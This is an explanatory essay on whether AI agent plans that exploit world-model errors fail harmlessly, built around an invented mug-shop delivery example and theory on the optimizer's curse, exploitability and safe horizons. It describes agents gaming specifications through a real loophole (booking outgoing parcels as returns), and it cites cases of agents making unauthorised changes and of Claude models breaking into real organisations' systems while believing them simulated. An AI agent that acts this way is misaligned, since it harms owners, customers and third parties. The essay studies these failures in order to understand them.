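# Do plans that exploit a model's errors fail safely when an AI agent acts in the real world?

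## Two kinds of exploit, and what failing safely requires

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as making bookings, editing files, sending messages or moving a robot's arm. Many agents choose their actions by planning. They generate several courses of action, predict how each would turn out, and carry out the one with the best prediction. The predictions come from a model of the world, and every such model has errors, so a plan can rank first because of an error rather than because it is good. Control engineers knew about this weakness long before language models existed.

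A plan that works only inside the model will fail in the world. That may make it less worrying than a plan that exploits a real gap in the rules and succeeds, depending on what happens as the first plan fails.

### Three plans for cheaper delivery

In an invented example, a shop sells mugs by post. It sends about 200 parcels a week at £6 each, so its delivery bill is £1,200 a week. The owner gives an agent access to the order system and the courier's booking site, and tells it to cut the bill.

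An agent's *world model* is whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions. For a robot this could be a trained network, and for an engineering program it could be a handwritten simulator. The shop's agent runs on a language model, and its world model is mostly that model's reasoning about couriers and parcels. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as a learned representation. Zhu still treats language models as implicit world models, because text is full of actions and their consequences, and a system that learns to predict text picks up some knowledge of what leads to what. Zhu adds that this training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over many steps.

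The *planner* is the part of the system that generates candidate plans, scores them and picks one. It can be a separate program or a language model that drafts five options and compares them. *Inference-time search* is the computation used to generate and compare candidates after training, while the system is in use. Many planners weight each future step γ times as much as the step before it, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps to which the planner gives much weight. With weekly steps and γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is ten weeks, and losing the courier account a year from now would count for about 0.4% of its full value in the score.

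Suppose the search turns up three plans.

- **Smaller boxes.** The mugs fit the courier's next size band down, at £5 a parcel. The agent predicts a bill of £1,000, and £1,000 is what the shop pays. This is the sort of thing the owner had in mind.
- **Friday batches.** The agent holds orders back and books the whole week's parcels together on Friday, because it believes that the courier takes 30% off any batch of 150 or more. It predicts a bill of £840. The courier ended that offer two years ago, so the bill stays at £1,200.
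- **The returns tariff.** The courier charges a flat £3 for returned goods, and its site does not check which way a parcel is travelling. The agent books every outgoing parcel as a return. It predicts £600, and the shop pays £600.

The Friday plan is a *model-error exploit*, meaning that it scores well only because the world model mispredicts its result. The returns plan uses a *real loophole*, an unintended route to the goal or score that the actual environment permits, so it works when the agent carries it out. The word "exploit" doesn't imply bad intent in either case, and the agent with the Friday plan is simply mistaken about what the plan will do.

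Both ideas have formal versions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by comparing policies, a policy being a rule for choosing actions in every situation. Write J(π, T) for the total discounted reward to expect from policy π if the world behaves as T describes. Two descriptions of the world, T and T′, are exploitable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

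J(π, T) > J(π′, T) and J(π′, T′) > J(π, T′).

So the two descriptions rank the policies differently. At the shop, the Friday batches save £360 a week and the smaller boxes £200 in the agent's world model, but with the real courier the batches save nothing and the boxes still save £200. The paper compares this with an earlier definition of *reward hacking*, in which the world stays fixed and two reward functions rank the policies differently. For example, the returns tariff beats the smaller boxes if the reward is a low delivery bill, but loses to them if the reward is what the owner would approve after reading the courier's terms. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use a broader and less technical term, *specification gaming*, for behaviour that meets an objective as literally stated without achieving the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who copies someone else's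 homework to get the answers right.

Each kind of exploit has a well-known example. An agent trained inside a learned copy of the video game Doom found tricks that worked only in the copy. An evolved circuit produced the desired oscillation by picking up radio signals from nearby computers.

The two kinds look alike from inside the planner. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) points out that when a planner searches inside a learned model, a low predicted cost can mean either that the plan is good or that the model underestimates the plan's cost. In the paper's tests, scores computed from the model's own predictions did not distinguish between these cases.

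Observing real results can help tell them apart. An agent can run a whole plan unchecked, or it can carry out part of the plan, observe the real result and plan again, which is called *replanning*. Zhu describes the usual form in control engineering, where the agent executes only the first action of each plan before observing again. The shop's agent might send one Friday batch, read the invoice and drop the idea. But replanning doesn't prevent every failure. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked five steps ahead succeeded in 23% of episodes when it saw only the starting point, and in 30% when it observed the real outcome after every step. The observations corrected its estimate of the current state, but it was still comparing a short imagined path with a distant target.

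### The argument, and the gap in it

For any plan, the predicted value equals the real value plus an error. The case for harmless failure then runs as follows.

1. Search picks the plan with the highest predicted value, so it favours plans whose error is large and positive.
2. When the agent carries the plan out, the world delivers the real value and not the error.
3. So the plan comes to nothing.

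The second step is close to true by definition, and a good deal of theory supports the first, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A plan comes to nothing only if its real value is about zero, as with the Friday batches, where all £360 of the predicted saving was error. If the courier had cut the discount to 10% instead of ending it, the plan would still have saved £120 a week, though smaller boxes would have been a better choice. If the courier had introduced a surcharge for large collections, the shop would have paid more than before. Once the error is subtracted from a plan's predicted value, the remainder can be positive, zero or negative, and the plan may also have effects that the score didn't measure.

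And "safely" is a further claim again. To *fail safely* is to miss the goal when carried out and leave no serious or lasting harm. To get from "the plan misses its goal" to that, the argument needs more premises:

- the attempt itself does no damage;
- someone can undo what it changed;
- someone notices;
- no more successful attempt follows.

The Friday plan already breaks the first of these. Customers wait up to a week for their mugs whatever the courier charges, because the plan delays their orders before the discount is due. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this kind of harm a *mistake*, meaning that the system's outputs directly cause harm and the system did not know that they would. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads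 it and causes an outage. They expect severe harm to come from mistakes much less often than from people who misuse AI or from systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent, since ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary. That is probably the best support for the optimistic view. But by "severe" they mean enough to significantly harm humanity, and they attribute the lower risk to precautions such as testing and staged deployment, not to any tendency of wrong plans to fail harmlessly.

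Precautions of that kind work only if they have a chance to take effect. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning*, an essay about agents that optimise a learned model of human approval, discusses the objection that people can correct such a model as soon as an agent starts to exploit it. The essay focuses mainly on an agent that devises a plan in a world model, without trying it out, and causes a disaster the first time it carries out the plan. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why a record of small, instructive failures is weak evidence about a plan that can't be carried out on a small scale.

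*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state: a full record of that state exists, whoever is acting already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. If any condition fails, the most anyone can do is compensate. The shop can send vouchers to customers whose mugs came a week late, but it can't undo the delay. If the agent had emailed the customer list to a stranger, restoring a backup wouldn't undo the disclosure. The paper is a preprint from a small company, with tests on local files, databases and browser drafts, but the condition about outsiders is hard to dispute. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a related distinction between an agent's beliefs and its changes to the world, which roll back in different ways. For example, the agent can drop its belief in the discount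 immediately, but the parcels will still have arrived late.

Rolling back can even do fresh damage. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint tends to word its requests slightly differently the second time. Outside systems treat them as new, and a payment can go out twice. Of the 435 works in the survey, 27 provide any rollback mechanism at all. (That is a count of publications, not of products in use.)

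Noticing an error depends on what the agent and the people around it can see. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives a simple example in which an agent deletes a file, changing the computer's state, but the command returns nothing informative. If the courier invoices monthly, the shop's agent runs four Friday batches before anyone learns that the discount does not exist.

A failed exploit can also affect the next attempt, because it can teach the agent, or its developers, where the world model was wrong. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner for a robot arm relied on grasps that missed a cube, because the world model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway. The researchers collected the failed runs, retrained the world model on them and then retrained the planner. With one of their two world models, success on the harder tasks rose from 66.6%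 to 84.8%. This is progress for a robot that moves cubes, but in the shop, the same kind of learning could bring the agent closer to a real loophole. It could read the invoice, rule out the discount and try the returns tariff next. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which examines why small language models repeat a command that has just failed, gives a similar warning. Once developers fix the habit, an agent that keeps trying new commands may do more damage than one that gets stuck. The paper offers this as a judgement and did not measure it.

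### Right about the goal, wrong about the rest

A plan relies on many predictions, and the one about the goal can be correct while others are wrong. Suppose the shop's order system issues a refund whenever a parcel counts as a return. Using the returns tariff then cuts the delivery bill to £600, as the agent predicted, but the shop also refunds every customer. The refunds are an *unpredicted side effect*, meaning a real effect that the world model failed to predict, whether or not the plan reaches its goal.

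Language-model agents can complete a task and also make changes the user did not authorise. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change they made with a list of authorised changes. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% also made an unauthorised change. That figure includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and the goal counted as met by default. On the unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%, and a check on the goal alone would have passed those runs. The benchmark measures whether changes were authorised, not whether they were harmful. It also does not show whether a model foresaw the extra change, so the 4.1% is not a rate of unpredicted side effects.

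An agent can also be wrong about which environment it is in. Developers often test agents in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of an environment where actions have no outside effect. If the shop's agent mistakes the courier's live site for a sandbox and books 200 collections to see how the returns tariff works, it may be right about what every button does and still send out real vans. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into the systems of three real organisations, mostly in the belief that these were part of a simulated exercise. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

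Sorting plans by the two predictions separately gives four cells.

| | Side effects predicted rightly | Side effects predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal predicted rightly** | *Smaller boxes:* the bill falls to £1,000 and nothing else changes. *Returns tariff:* the bill falls to £600 at the courier's expense, as predicted. | *Returns tariff with automatic refunds:* the bill falls to £600, and the shop unexpectedly refunds every order. *Live site taken for a sandbox:* the bookings go through, and real vans arrive. |
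| **Goal predicted wrongly** | *Expired discount code:* the agent types it in, the shop pays full price and the parcels leave on the usual day. *Friday batches:* full price, and customers wait, as predicted. | *Friday batches with cancellations:* full price, customers wait, and thirty of them unexpectedly cancel. |

Only the expired code is a clear case of failing safely. The Friday batches are in the same cell because the agent foresaw the delay, but the score counted pounds spent on delivery and gave the delay no weight. The smaller boxes and the plain returns tariff also share a cell, since the agent predicted both correctly, but they differ in whether the owner and the courier would agree to the plan. The top right cell is a problem for anyone who relies on failure as a warning. The owner has a reason to look into the Friday plan if she gets a full-price invoice, but a bill of £600 encourages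 her to leave the agent alone.

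## Theory: why a longer search finds more of a model's errors

A planner can search longer by comparing more candidate plans or by following each plan further into the future. Both give the errors in its world model more influence over which plan it chooses, and theorists have worked out much of the mathematics for each.

### More candidates

Suppose an agent's prediction errors average zero. If it picked a plan at random, its prediction would be right on average. But a plan can rank first because it is good or because the agent overestimates it, and most top-ranked plans rank first partly for each reason.

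Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler (some figures were revised in a 2007 correction). *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, which compares the plan the agent picks with the plan that is truly best. The picked plan's predicted value is at least as high as the best plan's, because the agent picks the plan with the highest prediction, and its true value is at most as high. So the picked plan's error, meaning its predicted value minus its true value, is at least as large as the best plan's. The best plan's error averages zero, so the picked plan's error averages zero or more.

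In the standard example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their values are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85, even though no single estimate is biased. With ten options, the highest estimate averages 1.54. An approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 2.5 for 100 options. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions for the Mean* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives 3.85 for 10,000 options and 4.86 for a million.

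Suppose every plan the mug shop's agent could think of would really save £100 a week, and the agent's estimates of that saving have a standard deviation of £40.

| Plans compared | Average error of the winner, in standard deviations | Predicted saving | Real saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | £134 | £100 |
| 10 | 1.54 | £162 | £100 |
| 100 | 2.5 | £200 | £100 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | £254 | £100 |
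| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | £294 | £100 |

As the search gets longer, the predicted gain grows slowly, but the shop is still £100 better off in every row. The curse alone therefore doesn't show that a longer search does harm. It predicts only disappointment, meaning a gap between the predicted and actual results.

Searching is usually still worthwhile when the options differ in true value. If the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick, and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. (The 2006 paper printed 0.22 instead, and Ben-Haim still repeats that figure.) Errors that all the plans share also affect the choice less. If the agent overestimates the number of parcels, it overestimates every plan's saving in much the same way, so the ranking hardly changes.

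The table probably understates the problem for real agents, because it assumes that errors are normally distributed and have the same typical size for every plan. Either assumption could be wrong. DasGupta and colleagues show that for the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than the normal, the typical largest value grows almost in proportion to the number of draws. Their formula gives about 46 for 100 draws and about 4,600 for 10,000. If a world model's errors behave like that, a long search mostly finds the plan with the largest error.

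Uneven errors matter even in a short search. Suppose that an agent compares twenty plans, each of which would really save £100. Its estimates of the savings are off by around £10 for the ten familiar plans and by around £100 for the ten unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar plan will then have the highest estimate more than 99 times in 100. The search therefore leads the agent towards the plans it knows least about, including how much damage they might do.

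A better model may not solve this problem. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) tested this on the problem of assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built a simulation that closely resembled the real data, except that no assignment rule could beat random assignment. Then they fitted a predictive model, chose the assignments the model favoured and used predictions to estimate the benefit. The standard method estimated employment gains of around 60%, but the true gain was zero.

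The model was acceptable by the usual tests. Bastani and colleagues prove that such false gains can arise even when a model is accurate on new data, stable and well calibrated, when past assignments were random, and when a separately trained model evaluates the chosen policy. The false gains come from small, systematic biases. For example, modelling methods that guard against overfitting pull their estimates towards zero where data are scarce. The bias is small on the cases in the historical data, but a new policy changes the mix of cases and can shift it towards those where the bias is large. Training a second model in the same way can reproduce the bias, so if an agent's plans are checked only by a similar model, the checker may make the same mistake.

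The refugees in the simulation did no worse than under random assignment, so exploiting the model's errors failed without causing a loss, but only because the researchers designed the simulation that way. The result also doesn't show that real refugee matching is useless. After private correspondence about the critique, one of the teams that had reported gains from matching established them with a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes.

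To remedy the basic curse, Smith and Winkler proposed combining each estimate with a prior expectation of what plans of that kind are worth, then choosing by the adjusted figure. This pulls extreme estimates towards the prior expectation and, with the right prior, removes the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities would come from. An agent may have records to go on for a familiar plan, but the adjustment matters most for plans that nobody has tried.

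### Two world models that rank plans differently

The optimizer's curse concerns the size of a winner's error, whereas *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitability as errors reversing the ranking of two policies. Its main result is that, on any rich enough set of policies, such a reversal exists for every pair of world models unless the two rank all the policies identically (they are *equivalent*) or one of them gives every policy the same value (it is *trivial*).

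A set of policies is "rich enough" if it contains some policy together with every small variation on it, such as taking one action slightly more often and another slightly less. If the adjustment that most improves the real reward differs in direction from the one that most improves the predicted reward, even at one point in this region, then some small change raises the predicted reward but lowers the real one. The model therefore ranks the policies before and after that change in the wrong order. If the directions agree at every point in the region, the paper proves that the predicted and real rewards must rank all policies identically. An imperfect model therefore avoids this problem only if its errors never affect a ranking.

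Suppose the shop's Friday batch already holds 150 parcels, and another ten are due to go out in small boxes at £5 each. The agent considers moving the ten into the Friday batch in their old boxes. It predicts a discounted price of £4.20 each, which would save £8 in total. The courier charges £6 each, so the move costs the shop an extra £10.

The paper shows that the result still holds if the set contains only policies whose reward is within some small distance of the best achievable, or only policies that choose one action almost every time. Such reversals are therefore not limited to plans too poor or too random for an agent to consider.

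The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or that the difference is large. It also doesn't cover short lists of options, such as five plans that an agent drafts and compares. In one of the paper's examples, which has two states and three policies, one policy earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing and the third falls in between, whatever the actions lead to. Every possible world model therefore ranks the three correctly. The paper leaves open which conditions would make a finite list safe in general.

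The same paper connects model exploitation to reward hacking, its counterpart for reward functions. Whenever two policies rank in opposite orders under two world models, one can construct a second reward function that produces the same reversal in a single, correctly understood world. This function rewards the combinations of state and action that the misled agent's policy visits more often than the other policy does. At the shop, an onlooker could explain the Friday batches by supposing that the agent likes large Friday collections, rather than that it is mistaken about discounts.

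Some wrong goals can't be redescribed as false beliefs, although every false belief can be redescribed as a wrong goal. Suppose the owner wants red labels on the parcels, the agent's score counts blue ones, and nothing else matters to either. No false belief about what happens after the labelling could explain the agent's choice, because neither reward depends on what happens next. This is a result about rankings, and it doesn't mean that the two kinds of failure do similar damage.

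### Looking further ahead

Tiny reversals hardly matter in practice, so the paper also defines a graded version. Two world models are *ε-exploitable* if there is a pair of policies where one scores more than ε above the other in the first model and more than ε below it in the second. The tolerance ε is measured in reward, which lies between 0 and 1 at each step.

The model's error, δ, is a *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to any outcome or set of outcomes. It is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if each rules out what the other expects. Here it compares predictions of the next state, and δ is the worst case over every state and action. The *safe horizon* is then

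H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

As long as the planner's effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is no longer than H, the two models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies.

With a tolerance of ε = 1, the full reward for one step, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is then 11 steps for an error of δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for δ = 0.0001, so a model a hundred times as accurate lets the agent plan only about nine times as far ahead.

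The derivation starts from an existing result called the simulation lemma, which limits how much two models can differ over the value of any one policy. For an effective horizon of h steps, the limit is

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

A reversal larger than ε requires the models' disagreements over the two policies to add up to more than 2ε. This is impossible if B is at most ε, so solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon.

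The paper gives an example that reaches the limit exactly, so no one can improve the formula without further assumptions. An agent receives a reward of 1 at every step while it stays in a good state, and nothing once it enters a bad state, which it can never leave. One action is safe, and the other sends the agent to the bad state with probability δ. The agent's model swaps the two actions, so the agent chooses the risky one. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, it expects a total of 11 and gets 10. With an effective horizon of 101, it expects 101 and gets 50.5, half of what it expected, even though the model's error at each step is the same.

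The bound is harsh partly because ε stays at 1 while the total at stake grows with the horizon. If the designer tolerates a loss of one tenth of the largest possible total, the same bound allows about 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and about 1,110 at δ = 0.0001, so the horizon grows almost in proportion to accuracy. Going past the safe horizon also doesn't guarantee a large reversal. In one of the paper's small test cases, with γ = 0.9 and a very inaccurate model (δ = 0.81), the largest reversal was 0.66, while the theorem allows up to 8.79. Another pair of models, with δ = 0.14, produced no reversals among the policies tested.

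A bigger practical obstacle is that δ is the model's maximum error over every situation the agent could meet. A model that is right about almost everything still has δ = 1 if it is certain of one thing that is false, as the shop's agent is certain of a discount that no longer exists. For δ = 1 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is two steps, however well the agent understands boxes, labels and invoices. A score of 99% on a test of predictions doesn't show that δ = 0.01. When the agent's world model is the reasoning of a language model, it is hard to see how anyone would measure δ.

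### Does a 1% error mean a 1% risk?

In an online discussion of AI alignment, one commenter conjectured that if an agent's model differs from reality by 1% in total variation distance, the difference could cause only about a 1% chance of failure. If so, a reasonably good model would be enough, even if it was far from perfect. The commenter offered this as a guess at the form a theorem might take, and a theorem of roughly that form exists.

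It applies to whole trajectories, from the start of a plan to its end. If the agent's probabilities for whole trajectories under a plan are within 1% of the real ones, failure can be at most one percentage point more likely than the agent thinks. This follows from the definition of the distance.

Error per step, by contrast, can accumulate over a trajectory. If every step carries a 1% chance of an irreversible failure that the model leaves out, the model's error is only 1% at each step, but the chance that the plan has failed is 9.6% after 10 steps, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. The conjecture is right for the first kind of error but badly wrong for error per step, which is what δ measures in the safe-horizon formula.

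Even the version for whole trajectories needs the error to be small for the plan the agent picks, not just on average over plans. If the average error over 10,000 plans is 1%, the agent's predictions could be completely wrong for 100 of them and perfect for the rest. If one of those 100 looks better than every other plan, the search will pick it, and its chance of failure could be anything up to 100%.

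### Would a sensible agent search like this?

Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, have argued over whether a capable agent would make this mistake. The worry depends on the agent scoring every plan it can generate and carrying out the one with the highest score. Critics object that a sensible agent would evaluate its method of choosing plans as well as the plans themselves. It would expect unrestricted maximisation to find plans that exploit errors in its scoring, so it would choose a different method. People already plan like this. They build on approaches that have worked for them before, and they don't pay someone to write the most convincing plan imaginable and then follow it.

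Defenders of the worry replied that an agent can learn from what worked only if it can reliably tell what did. They added that habits learned in training protect against the flaws that training exposed, but a new environment exposes others. And if the flaw lies in what the agent values, the agent will see the resulting plan as an unusually good idea rather than a trap. The critics answered that the existence of a flaw doesn't make an agent steer towards it, since the agent could put its effort in so many other directions.

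That argument was mainly about flaws in an agent's values, and the objection seems stronger for flaws in its world model. An agent that wants a lower delivery bill fails by its own standard when it picks the Friday batches, so it has good reason to distrust plans of that type, but no such reason to distrust the returns tariff, which does lower the bill. If foresight works as the critics expect, it should make plans that exploit model errors rarer without reducing the use of real loopholes.

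But an agent can want to avoid its model's errors without knowing where they are. The optimizer's curse occurs even with three options, so restricting the search reduces it but does not eliminate it. The agent also has to evaluate its planning methods with the same flawed world model it uses to evaluate plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* lists planning methods with some of this caution built in. Robust planners score each plan by its worst result over a set of plausible models, and a method called MOReL treats poorly understood transitions as dead ends. These methods help when the agent can recognise its own uncertainty. The shop's agent had no doubts about the discount, so caution about uncertain predictions would not have stopped it.

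### Lost reward and harm to others

All these results measure loss in the agent's own reward. In the example with the good and bad states, the agent gets a reward of 10 instead of 11 whether the bad state is an idle computer or a warehouse on fire. Two world models can produce the same ranking of the shop's plans by delivery cost but completely different predictions of how those plans affect the customers and the courier.

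A designer could include harm in the reward, but this shortens the safe horizon. Suppose an ordinary good step still earns 1 but a step spent in a disaster earns −999, so rewards span a range of 1,000. For rewards with a wider range, the paper's result requires dividing the tolerance by that range. To keep the same tolerance as before, one good step's worth, the designer has to set ε = 0.001. With δ = 0.01, the safe horizon falls from 11 steps to about 1.1. Making the model a hundred times as accurate extends it to 3.7.

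## Theory: how testing plans against reality changes which exploits survive

The results so far mostly assume that an agent ranks its plans by predicted value and carries out the top one. In practice, an agent can test a plan before committing to it, or try another when one fails. If it does this in the live environment, it will reject plans that depend on a false prediction but keep plans that use a real loophole, because by definition the prediction is false there and the loophole exists. A test run elsewhere can pass a plan of the first kind if the prediction happens to hold there, and will pass one of the second kind only if the loophole exists there too.

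### Four places to test a plan

The mug shop's agent could test its plans in its own reasoning, in an explicit world model, in a sandbox or on the courier's live site.

When the agent checks a plan only in its own reasoning, it drafts the Friday batches, works out the courier's charge using the 30% discount it remembers, and approves the plan. The check uses the same belief that produced the plan, so the Friday batches pass, and so does the returns tariff. A second look can still catch an arithmetic mistake, a batch of 140 parcels that misses the threshold of 150, or information the agent had but overlooked, such as an end date on the offer. But if none of the agent's information contradicts the discount, thinking for longer won't help.

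An explicit world model could be a spreadsheet that calculates the courier's charges. The Friday plan fails harmlessly in the spreadsheet if someone built it from the current price list, but passes if they used the same old leaflet as the agent. The plan to use the returns tariff passes only if the spreadsheet counts an outgoing parcel as a return, so an author who assumed that returns travel towards the shop would block the loophole by accident. The spreadsheet also adds new errors. If a faulty formula gives crates over 20 kg a negative price, a long search is likely to produce a plan that exploits it by packing the mugs in crates.

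A sandbox could be a copy of the courier's booking site that runs the same software but sends no vans. The returns tariff passes, because the copy and the live site both lack the check that would stop it. The Friday plan fails if the copy uses current prices. Tricks that depend on differences between the copy and the live site also pass. For example, a test site may accept made-up card numbers, and a plan that relies on them will then fail on the live site, like any other model-error exploit. The sandbox also leaves out the customers who wait a week for a mug and the courier's staff who audit returns at the end of the month. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make a similar point about training. Developers can ensure that no mistake is permanent in a controlled lab, but a sufficiently general agent will meet unfamiliar situations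 once it leaves.

On the live site, the agent sends one Friday batch and reads the invoice. The Friday plan fails regardless of what any model predicted, and the returns tariff plan passes at £3 a parcel. This is the only one of the four tests that catches every false prediction about the bill, but it is also the only one in which a failed plan can do real damage.

Even a live test covers only what the agent measures. If the agent reads only the courier's invoice, the returns tariff passes the test even when it triggers a refund on every order. The scale of the test also matters, because a courier that overlooks three mislabelled parcels may notice 200.

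### A thousand candidates

As an invented example, suppose a search produces 1,000 candidate plans, and the world model rates each between 0 and 1. It rates ten model-error exploits at 0.95, one real loophole at 0.90, and twenty solutions of the kind the owner intended at 0.80. The other 969 plans have lower ratings and don't work. The outcome then depends heavily on what the agent does after a plan fails.

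An agent that makes a single unchecked attempt picks one of the ten model-error exploits and fails. If the failure does no harm, this case gives the optimistic argument its strongest support, because the model's errors have kept the agent from using the loophole.

An agent that tries the plans on the list in order fails ten times and reaches the loophole on attempt 11. The loophole works, so the agent stops. It never tries an intended solution, although the next one on the list would also have worked.

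If each failed attempt has a 2% chance of doing lasting damage, the chance that ten failures do none is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, which leaves a risk of about 18%. Plaut and colleagues base their theory on the same kind of product, multiplying together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including small-scale harm such as a serious medical error. The rounds don't have to be independent, as long as each chance is calculated on the assumption that no catastrophe has happened yet. Most learning theory instead adds up an agent's losses and requires only that the average loss per round shrink towards zero, so a learner can make any number of serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

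The agent also can't observe the 2% risk. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that in the real world one observes only whether a catastrophe occurred, never how likely it was. About four times in five, the agent in the example reaches the loophole after ten harmless failures, the same record it would have if failures carried no risk. This record is weak evidence of safety, since even a 26% risk per attempt would produce it about one time in twenty.

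The agent finds the loophole first because the loophole ranks above the intended solutions. Testing only eliminates the false plans ranked higher still. If the agent tried the 1,000 candidates in random order, the first plan to work would be the loophole only one time in 21, but the agent would fail about 45 times on average before any plan worked. If the loophole were rated 0.75, it would rank below the intended solutions, and the agent would find one of those on attempt 11. Loopholes often score well, as the returns tariff does, because they avoid a sacrifice that the intended solution requires, but they are not guaranteed to rank higher.

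Suppose a better model leaves only one model-error exploit at the top of the agent's list instead of ten. The agent then fails once, at a 2% risk of lasting damage, and reaches the loophole on attempt 2. The better model greatly reduces the risk of damage before the agent reaches the loophole, but the agent also reaches it much sooner. If the owner allows only five attempts, the agent with ten model-error exploits never reaches the loophole, though it runs a risk of nearly 10% of causing lasting damage. The agent with one still reaches the loophole within that limit.

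### What one failure can teach

So far the agent has ruled out one plan per failure, but a failure can rule out more. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) describes CMAX, a method for robots whose models are wrong and hard to repair. The robot plans with its model, takes one action and compares the result with the prediction. If they differ, CMAX leaves the model's predictions unchanged but heavily penalizes taking that action in that state, and the robot plans again. When there are too many states to list, CMAX applies the same penalty to that action in any nearby state, so one surprise can rule out several plans.

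The ten model-error exploits at the shop might all depend on the expired discount, with one using Friday batches, another Thursday batches, another fortnightly batches and so on. One full-price invoice would then rule out all ten. If the exploits came from three separate false beliefs, three failures would be enough to rule them out.

| Plans rated above the loophole | Failures first | Loophole reached on | Risk of lasting damage |
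|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, crossed off one at a time | 10 | Attempt 11 | 18% |
| Ten, based on three false beliefs | 3 | Attempt 4 | 6% |
| Ten, based on one false belief | 1 | Attempt 2 | 2% |
| One | 1 | Attempt 2 | 2% |

An agent that learns well from a failure therefore behaves like an agent with a better model. It does less damage before finding the loophole and finds it sooner.

Vemula and colleagues prove that their robot reaches its goal despite the errors. If it can search every state before each move, the number of steps is at most the number of states multiplied by one more than the number of wrong predictions. On a grid of 100 cells with four wrong predictions, that is at most 500 steps. The proof assumes that the goal is reachable from every state, so no mistake can permanently strand the robot. It also assumes that there is always a route to the goal that avoids everything the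 robot has learned to distrust. The guarantee is therefore useful for a robot that slips on ice and ends up one cell too far along, but of little use when a failed attempt could do permanent damage.

CMAX avoids mispredicted actions, even those that turn out better than predicted. A successor, *CMAX++* (2020), estimates their real value so that later plans can use them. Suppose the shop's agent accidentally mislabels one outgoing parcel and pays £3 for it. It would avoid that label in future if it followed CMAX's rule, but with *CMAX++* it would learn that the label gets the returns tariff and could use it again. The comparison suggests that an agent that learns the real value of mispredicted actions will also keep the loopholes it finds by accident, although neither paper is about loopholes.

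Other methods correct the predictions themselves. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a method that feeds real observations back into a robot's world model as the robot works, and reports that this reduces prediction error by up to 76.4% without retraining. The benefit of observing also depends on how the agent plans. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, observing after every step helped only slightly when the planner looked five steps ahead, but it raised the success rate from 36% to 52% when the planner looked thirty steps ahead and its imagined path could reach the target.

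It is often easiest to test the belief behind a plan instead of the plan itself. The shop's agent could ask the courier whether the discount still applies, which would eliminate all the batch plans before any mug was late. This works only if the agent realises which belief the plan depends on and thinks to question it.

The agent could also ask the owner. Plaut and colleagues argue that an agent that learns only by trying things can't reliably avoid permanent mistakes, because it can't know which untried actions would be disastrous. They therefore let the agent ask a mentor to show it what to do in its current situation. But in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often over time is still nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one.

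The outlook improves if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. The agent can then act alone in familiar situations and ask in unfamiliar ones. Over time, the rate at which it asks questions and its total extra risk compared with the mentor both fall towards zero.

Asking a person catches different exploits than testing against reality does. The owner would probably reject the returns tariff as soon as the agent described it, whereas no live test of the delivery bill would catch it. But she might well approve the Friday batches if she remembers the discount too.

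### Better world models cut both ways

As a world model improves, an agent planning with it finds fewer false routes to the goal, but may also find more real ones. An agent with a crude model of the courier's site doesn't know that the booking form has a field for returns, but a more detailed model can let it predict that nobody checks the field.

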